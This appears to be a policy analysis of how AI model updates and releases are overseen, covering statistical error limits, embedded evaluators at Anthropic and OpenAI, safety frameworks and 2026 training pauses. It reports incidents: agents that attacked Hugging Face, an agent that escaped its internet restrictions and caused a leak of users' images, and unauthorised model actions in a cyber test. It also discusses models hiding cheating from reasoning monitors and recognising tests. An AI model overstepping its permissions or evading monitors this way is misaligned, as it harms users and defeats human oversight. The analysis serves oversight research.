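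Systems that improve themselves produce many more updates. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a release rule for a language model with 4 billion parameters. A candidate must beat the current version in a test at the 5% level, and its accuracy on the test sets of earlier releases may not drop by more than 5 points. If ten candidates in a row were no better than the current version and their tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the 5% test could be as high as 40%. The accuracy condition prevents bio-creep only if the developer measures the drop from a fixed score rather than the latest one.

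*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies AI agents that reuse one benchmark to evaluate their own changes. Its method, REUSE, limits the chance of accepting any change that is not a real improvement. In experiments, REUSE reduced the share of false improvements among accepted changes from as much as 20.7% to zero, and final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

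### An error limit with no end date

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, limit the chance of ever deploying a bad version of an AI agent, however many updates there are. They studied agents that run statistical tests. One agent decided whether two versions of a drug are equivalent, and a version of that agent was bad if it wrongly declared equivalence too often.

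The total error allowance is 0.5%, of which 0.1% is reserved for checking a standard analysis that serves as the reference. Each update gets a smaller share of the remaining 0.4% than the one before. The first gets 0.24%, the second 0.06% and the tenth 0.002%. These shares shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 0.4%, however many updates there are.

With scarce data, this would lead to alpha-death. Sun and colleagues avoid it by freezing each update and testing it on newly simulated studies in which the drugs are not equivalent. These studies need only computing time, and the number required grows slowly as updates continue.

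In the experiment, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. The agent was supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time when the drugs weren't equivalent.

| Method | Runs that deployed a version above 5% | Highest error rate | Power compared with the best valid choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy every update | 100% | Up to 9.8% | Not comparable |
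| Test on the same fixed set each time | 20% | Above 5% | Not comparable |
| Choose only from options set in advance | 0% | 5% or less | 52% |
| Test on new simulations with shrinking allowances | 0% | 4.5% | 82% |

The results depended on the task. In a similar experiment with an agent that decided whether to launch new features in a shopping app, the fixed test set worked well because it happened to cover every situation in which the updates caused harm.

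In one run of the shopping experiment, Claude proposed checking the results every day, which raised the false-positive rate to 17%. After the test rejected this update, Claude proposed a rule that allowed an early launch only for very small p-values and adjusted the threshold on the last day. This rule is similar to the stopping boundaries that drug trials use.

Simulation works here because a statistician can create a study in which the correct answer is known, but nobody can generate unlimited realistic cases of harms such as a chatbot helping an attacker. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can't tell simulated studies from real ones, but language models often recognise tests.

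### Change control plans for medical devices

The FDA already lets companies update some AI software without a new application for each change, provided the changes are listed in a predetermined change control plan. The company submits this plan when it first applies to sell a device, and the FDA reviews the two together. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should also explain how the company will develop, validate and introduce the changes, and assess their impact.

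The FDA had proposed a similar system in 2019. Feng and colleagues wrote their paper on bio-creep partly because that proposal had no specific rules for deciding which updates to approve. The FDA issued a draft of the guidance in April 2023 and finalised it in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). It issued the present version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

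In its summary of the guidance, the FDA asks for a validation method but doesn't set an error limit for a whole series of updates. A company could validate each change separately at the 5% level, and the chance of at least one false approval would still grow with the number of updates. Sun and colleagues suggest their method as a statistical framework for updates under these plans.

A general-purpose AI developer could write a similar plan for routine changes, such as adding examples to the training data for refusals. Planning for an unexpected failure would be much harder, because the developer doesn't yet know what the repair will be. A plan that allowed any change that fixes a safety problem would give a reviewer almost nothing to assess.

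Even for medical software, Feng and colleagues doubt that an automatic policy can run forever, because limiting errors indefinitely would block too many good updates. They suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving changes in between. For an AI developer that updates its model every two weeks, a window of 15 updates covers about seven months. A limit of 0.2 would allow up to a 20% chance of a bad approval in that time, so developers and reviewers would have to decide whether that is acceptable for the harms in question.

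## Giving independent evaluators a committee's role inside AI developers

An error limit on a series of updates holds only if someone other than the developer keeps the test data and counts every attempt. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside organisations that might do part of this work. These organisations' staff, called embedded evaluators, assess the developer from inside, with access to its internal models, data and employees. How closely their role resembles that of a data monitoring committee depends on their contracts.

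### From a pledge to a contract

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators would be able to watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

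Both companies also said that evaluators should control their own findings. But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Another would have barred anyone embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators, according to one person familiar with the matter.

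Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it made major redactions.

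The replies don't settle the dispute, because a company that gives up control of the text can still decide what is confidential. Details of how a developer trains a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of danger.

In late September both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but does not specify how to carry it out. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter that more than 200 researchers signed. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

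### Anthropic's levels of access

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR nearly the same access as an employee, on terms described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

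Other evaluators get less information than METR and weaker publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also developing an intermediate level of access, which would give evaluators more information than SecureBio receives and publication rights like METR's.

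The consultancy Accenture is evaluating Anthropic's models through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, and holding equity in the company they assess would rule them out. Other ties matter too. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and Tom's Guide reported that the two companies already run a joint business group. The evaluators' letter argued against this kind of side business. Accenture has a reason to want Anthropic's products to sell, and a similar interest in a drug's sales would probably disqualify a doctor from its trial's committee.

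METR published its first report under the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. The report assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

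Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that report, which is hard to reconcile with "narrowly defined" redactions. The terms were similar on this point for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the companies approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. The new arrangement gave METR much deeper access, but readers still largely have to trust METR's reasoning.

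A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. Anthropic refused because publishing the redacted material could speed up other developers' work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote back on 4 December asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Anthropic's answer had treated sharing the report with the committee as the same thing as publishing it, but a reason for not publishing a trade secret isn't automatically a reason for keeping it from legislators. In drug trials, the FDA can ask for the monitoring committee's records once the trial is over.

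### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI has linked the agreements to the accord, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; six people for four months |
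| Goodfire, which studies how models work internally | Models during training runs, to debug and align them | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | At first, only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score well) | A handful of models for six weeks |

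Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which, from early December, Transluce staff can question the models, read their unedited reasoning and review selected internal tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. It also receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

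At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish any results about it. This restriction matters more than it would for a drug, because a model can do damage before release. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a separate rule for conversations with employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off during part of a training run, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the run's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

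The rule has a sound purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But under it, the company hears an employee's account before the public does, and an engineer who expects that may not talk. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it may suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

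Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce doesn't consider its own access employee-like. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work, but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment.

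### How the evaluators compare with a trial committee

| | Drug trial committee | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints it? | The sponsor or its steering committee | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays? | The sponsor | METR takes no payment | Anthropic | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing |
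| What does it see? | All outcomes by arm | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Less than METR | Selected models, tests and records |
| Does the company see the evidence first? | Normally not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What may it publish? | Normally nothing during the trial | Its conclusions, after redactions | Less than METR | Its conclusions on released models, after redactions |
| Can it stop anything? | No, it advises the sponsor | No | No | No |

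The non-profit evaluators are more financially independent than a trial committee, whose members accept fees from the sponsor. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but it still depends on developers for access to their models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, and their experience shows how this can affect a report. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had. They also disclosed that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected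 how they drafted and redacted the report.

A committee member who hopes for another appointment is in a similar position. But a trial's statistician sends the committee data on an agreed schedule, so members don't have to discover for themselves that something is missing.

The trial committee also meets when there is a decision to make, but METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to be repeated periodically, without tying it to releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a day after announcing its four assessors and weeks before Transluce was due to start, so Transluce's findings can affect only later releases.

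Neither a trial's data monitoring committee nor an AI developer's independent evaluators can stop a trial or a release. But under CTTI's recommendations for drug trials, regulators would hear of a company's disagreement with its committee and could act themselves. An AI developer that ignores its evaluators risks mainly bad publicity, and the public may never see the evidence. Redaction therefore weakens evaluators' influence more than secrecy weakens a trial committee's.

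### Where a board committee fits

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, has more power than the assessors. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, and will give it the complete, unredacted report.

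OpenAI already has assessors who examine the evidence and a committee that can hold back a model, but they are separate bodies. If the assessors reported to the committee before each major release, the two together would resemble a trial's monitoring committee with more authority than trials allow. For now, the six-week pilot isn't scheduled around releases, and the committee otherwise depends largely on management for information.

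Board members are also less independent of the company than a trial's committee members are meant to be of the sponsor. They have a duty to the organisation and may have approved the strategy that a delay would disrupt. This conflict is weaker for a foundation's directors than for executives whose shares gain value with each release, but an outside doctor on a trial committee has no comparable responsibility for the sponsor's success.

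### Why a developer can't be blinded like a sponsor

Even with a well-paid, independent committee that had full access, an AI developer would still know the results, unlike a trial sponsor kept blind to interim data. Novo Nordisk didn't need FLOW's interim results to make semaglutide, because it had settled on the molecule before the first patient enrolled and could keep producing the same injection whatever the committee saw.

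An AI developer can't train a model without seeing test results. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and the developer uses further tests to choose between checkpoints, find bad behaviour and decide what to train next.

As a result, the developer sees everything and decides what to keep from the evaluators, which is the reverse of the secrecy in a trial. Goodfire's work at OpenAI differs most from the trial model because its main purpose is to help the company's researchers improve training.

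### Results that training teams could do without

Training teams need many evaluation results but not all of them, and the clearest ones to withhold are those from a test reserved for release decisions. Evaluators would write the questions, run them on the finished model and tell the training team only whether the model had passed. This would limit how far the developer could tune the next model to the test.

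Keeping evaluators' questions from the developer is harder than locking away a trial's list of treatment codes. The developer holds the model's weights, so the questions normally pass through its computers and appear in its logs. The contract would have to bar staff from reading those logs or training on them, and someone would have to check that the developer complied. Reuters reported a proposal to have company employees watch evaluators at work, which would reveal the questions to the developer.

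Evaluators also can't keep serious failures secret if people are at risk, and after disclosing even a few, they have to replace the whole set of tests. Take the earlier example of a model that failed 8 of 100 tests and then learned only those eight answers. If the evaluators replaced just those eight questions, the model would have about a 51% chance of passing all 100, because it would probably pass the other 92 again.

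Evaluators could also withhold some monitoring results from the training team. Suppose a monitor reads the model's reasoning and flags signs of cheating. If the team trains the model until the flags disappear, the model may have stopped cheating or only stopped writing about it. Evaluators could run a second monitor and never let its flags affect training. If it detected something dangerous, they could tell the staff responsible for containing the model, who could halt the run without revealing to the training team what the monitor had detected. Whether OpenAI would detect reasoning about subversion, a question Apollo raised, depends on keeping some such signals out of training.

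Developers can also keep test transcripts out of the training data, even when staff have read them. A model trained on descriptions of a test may recognise it later, and a confidentiality rule for employees does not prevent this.

Harm in real use is the hardest result to keep from developers. They have to see incidents quickly to contain them, and developers with their own logs can count the incidents themselves. Doctors in a blinded trial also see and treat side effects, but they can't compare the groups because they don't know who received the drug. A staged release usually has no comparison group, so there are no group assignments to hide. Independent reviewers could still decide which events count as serious incidents without the company's involvement.

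All of this requires a barrier within the company between the people who train models and the people who judge them. Anthropic already has risk assessment teams, and METR's access roughly matches theirs, so the barrier could separate those teams from the training staff. Senior executives would still be on both sides, since they decide what to train and when to release it. In a clinical trial, a sponsor that breaks its blinding risks having a regulator reject the trial, which gives its executives a reason not to look at interim results. An AI developer would need some comparable penalty to give its executives the same reason.

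### A supervisor who could say no

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, concentrate on authority. They regard an evaluator with a desk in the building and the right to publish as an auditor, and they propose a supervisor with the power to halt certain actions. Their model is banking, which Anthropic has also cited in support of embedded evaluators. They argue that bank supervision depends on three things that Anthropic's plan leaves out:

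- The bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it.
- Everyone knows how a concern escalates from a question to a warning and then to an order.
- At the top of that ladder the supervisor can act, for example by blocking a dividend.

Under this proposal, an independent team would work inside each major developer. All participating developers would pay into a fund run by a separate body, so no company would directly pay its own evaluators. If one of four equal contributors withdrew in anger, the fund would lose a quarter of its money, whereas a company that pays its own evaluators can cut off all their funding.

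A concern would go to a named senior person at the developer, then to its board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could ultimately block a short, published list of actions. The proposal's examples are starting a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). The person with this authority would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

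On the six points, the supervisor would differ from a trial committee mainly in payment and power. One reason to give the supervisor more power is that no agency comparable to the FDA decides on most AI releases. If a drug sponsor ignores a trial committee's good advice, the FDA can still refuse to approve the drug.

The proposal needs a contract to begin, but no new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to New York's bank clearing house, which examined its member banks before the United States had a central bank and could suspend or expel them. They expect the arrangement would need legislation to last. They also ask developers to publish who holds each power to stop and whether anyone has ever used or tested it, which developers can do now on their own.

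Their evidence is largely analogies. They compared their questions with fifty older arrangements, from football referees to quarantine, and they acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not show that the measures would work. They also discuss a counterexample from banking. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

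### The case against outside authority

Few people are qualified for the job. METR is already assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo had done joint research with OpenAI before its team began working inside the company. A rule against working at two developers at once would worsen the shortage. Even experts may be unable to tell what the evidence shows. In METR's November assessment, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. A supervisor would sometimes have to stop a multibillion-dollar project on evidence that the best-informed people interpret differently.

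This uncertainty is a reason for a supervisor to use judgement cautiously, but not a strong reason to leave the decision with the developer. The developer's staff face the same uncertainty and have more to gain from resolving it in favour of release.

Trade secrets are a more practical obstacle. A supervisor needs to see the information that competitors would most like to have, and companies preparing to go public have a lot to lose from a leak. Supervisors paid from a common fund wouldn't have to share information across developers, because a different team could work at each one, with cooling-off periods before anyone moved to another. Authority to stop a release could make secrecy easier to accept, because a supervisor could act on evidence that the public never sees, whereas an evaluator who can only publish has to argue with the developer over each piece of evidence in the report. The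 public would then have to trust the supervisor, so another body, such as a legislative committee, would need confidential access to the full record.

Security is a separate concern, because some of what evaluators see could help attackers. Each additional person with access to unreleased models is another possible source of a leak, and a team with access as broad as METR's would be a valuable target. Both companies reduce this risk by having evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment. But using that equipment lets the developer observe what evaluators are doing, which can make it harder to keep a reserved test secret.

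Developers are likely to object most to delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the polling of launch controllers before a rocket flight, where a single objection holds the launch. If four reviewers could each block a release, and each wrongly objected to 5% of acceptable models independently of the others, they would hold up about 19% of acceptable models. Reviewers who see the same evidence would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but having four reviewers would also help less.

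A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. If one developer stops while its competitors continue, it may lose its position without making anyone safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, so they ask for publication first and leave the power to stop for a contract that several companies would sign.

Checking too slowly also causes problems. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026, but the company understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A developer that updates its model every two weeks would have produced about four more versions by then. A supervisor with no authority to hold back the next version would be investigating a model that the company had already replaced.

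## Deciding in advance what a bad result will stop

A supervisor with the power to stop a release still needs a rule for when to use it. Before the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial had any results, its board knew which outcome it would judge by, how large a difference would justify stopping and when it would review the data. AI developers' closest equivalent is a safety framework, a published policy on severe risks. These frameworks are clearer about which abilities would be dangerous than about what the developer will stop doing if a model has them.

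### What three developers have committed to

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. A new release doesn't require a full report, but Anthropic must publish a shorter analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

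The policy has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it could:

- help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the rare experts needed to design new ones;
- carry out lasting sabotage in an organisation that relies on it heavily;
- automate AI research, or speed it up dramatically.

Crossing a threshold commits Anthropic to certain protections but doesn't by itself stop training or release. The company promises a delay in only two situations, both involving models that cross the research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are as good.

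Suppose three companies have such models and one of them has weak safeguards. Neither promise applies, so Anthropic may go ahead, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The promise about a lead can also lapse before a danger is contained. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed six months to contain the danger, its obligation to delay would end once the delay had used up its lead.

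Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

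OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High level below the Critical level that Astra reached. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release. A group of the company's safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. This resembles a trial, except that the advisers work for the sponsor. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

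Google DeepMind's framework, as METR described version 3.0 in December 2025, defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment, and sets conditions for halting both release and development. A model reaches the first level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Two careful assessors could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has reached that level. Meta has promised more bluntly to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if the company can't reduce the risk.

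In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, scored twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across all twelve would have scored 54%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. The scores measure what the companies wrote, not what they do, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework in February 2026.

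### Why Anthropic dropped its fixed tests

Anthropic's earlier policy looked more like a trial protocol. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It also required testing every three months. In 2024 Anthropic changed the testing interval to a fourfold increase in effective computing or six months of accumulated improvements. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a required argument that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

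Anthropic said it made these changes because testing every three months left teams less time to improve their methods, and tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or raise unnecessary alarms. It also said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Those are good reasons for changing the questions, but they don't explain why the pass mark had to be dropped too. A trial's protocol specifies the outcome to measure and the cutoff without naming the patients who will enrol. Similarly, a developer could specify the harm to measure and its highest acceptable rate, then write new questions for each test.

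The pledge outlasted the fixed tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

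### Five stops in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI halted or delayed work at least five times in the second half of 2026.

| What stopped | Did a rule written beforehand require it? | Who saw the evidence? | What ended the stop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some OpenAI training, for two weeks (announced in August) | Partly | OpenAI and expert assessors; METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in afterwards | New security requirements, for the largest run |
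| Some Anthropic training, for several weeks (announced around the start of September) | No | Anthropic; the UK AI Security Institute ran one of the tests | Anthropic's own decision |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models (September) | Only for the activity that set off an alert | OpenAI | Unclear on 1 December |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | No published pass mark | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
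| General release of Anthropic's new advanced models, and the start of training for new ones (November) | No | Anthropic | A six-week limit for training; releases wait for safeguards to keep pace |

OpenAI's August pause came closest to following a written rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause, the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The second reason comes from the framework, which requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities, so it was acting before it had proof. A safety rule should work this way, so that a developer can take precautions without first having to establish danger.

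The attack on Hugging Face fit the framework's capability thresholds less well, so OpenAI had to decide for itself how much to pause. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that smaller-scale training and testing continued, as did products for customers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused part of its development over safety.

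Anthropic's pause followed two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model during a British government cybersecurity test, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's policy allows such a pause but doesn't require one.

In September an OpenAI agent in a training task used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. Agents also gained unauthorised access to government websites. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report of 1 December, gave these details and said it was still unclear whether the resulting pause had ended. The Associated Press had reported in September that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition outsiders can't check. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November suggests that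 at least some testing had resumed by then.

*The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, reports that internal researchers raised the concerns that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a finished model at its own expense, but OpenAI published no standard that GPT-6.1 had failed and GPT-6.2 later passed.

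According to Webtekno, Anthropic says its latest pause did not follow a safety incident. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development. The company also postponed pre-training of new frontier models, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by six weeks. A fixed period is easy to verify but doesn't show whether the safeguards are ready. If they need ten weeks, training could start four weeks too soon.

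### A small rule that does name its trigger

OpenAI has written a more precise rule for individual training runs and tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes monitors meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

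The rule covers reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI extended it to all use of Astra with tools after concluding that the model might be Critical. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

This rule has a trigger, a deadline and a default, and uncertainty leads to a pause. It works because the stakes are low. A team that wrongly halts one training run may lose a few hours, whereas a company that wrongly holds back its main product could lose customers to a rival for months. The August and September pauses covered more than the activity that had gone wrong, and OpenAI's leaders had no comparable rule for deciding how much more to stop.

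### Stopping while competitors continue

A drug company that stops a trial loses time, but its rivals still can't sell an unapproved drug. AI developers have no such protection. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

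To test Anthropic's case for making its promises depend on competitors, suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and two careless rivals have a 4% chance each.

| What the careful developer does | Each rival's risk | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continues, without affecting its rivals | 4% | 8.8% |
| Stops, without affecting its rivals | 4% | 7.8% |
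| Continues, and its example makes rivals safer | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| Continues, and its competition makes rivals hurry | 4.5% | 9.7% |

Continuing is safer than stopping only if it lowers each rival's risk by more than about half a percentage point. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes it does, because other companies copy responsible practices when those practices lead job candidates to choose Anthropic. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's example makes others race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety. Nobody has measured either effect, so the argument doesn't settle whether dropping the pledge reduced the risk.

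The competitors could agree to stop together. Sam Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff in September, though Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared standards requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

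The company would prefer to base those thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would make them numerical, whereas most frameworks state their thresholds in words. But according to Webtekno, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. Altman and his co-author, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, did not propose a way to enforce the limits.

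Anthropic is working on the same problem. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Could a regulator approve AI models as the FDA approves drugs?

A regulator could make every competitor wait for the same evidence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to stop a company from proceeding based on the results. Both parts are needed, because a company could ignore the results if the regulator had no veto, and the regulator would have to rely on whatever evidence the company chose to provide if testing were optional.

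The veto also leads companies to test more before they apply, because the regulator's standard is usually higher than their own. A company that expects to seek approval for many future products has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. That incentive could be strong in AI, where developers release new models every few months.

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make the system work for drugs. The table applies them to frontier AI, drawing partly on later events.

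| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The regulator can identify the product | A molecule | The weights change with each retraining |
| It can identify the company responsible | One sponsor submits the application | Developers are known, but other companies adapt and deploy their models |
| Tests can measure the risk | Many harms, such as liver damage, are familiar and common enough to count | The worst harms have never happened |
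| The regulator knows when companies test | Sponsors register the drug before human trials | Companies test on their own computers |
| It knows when companies develop a product | Insurers and doctors help to keep unapproved drugs off the market | Companies use models internally before anyone outside knows of them |
| The industry is small enough to oversee | Few companies work on each disease | Few companies train the most capable models |

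Frontier AI meets the last condition best. Carpenter and Ezell think the other conditions could be serious obstacles, and that harm from AI may spread from one system or user to others. They don't rule out approval, but they recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests before adopting a complete system. They take no position on whether the FDA's approach is the best one even for drugs.

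The fifth condition has become harder to meet since 2024. A regulator that only approved releases would have had no say over the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Amodei's proposal and Europe's powers

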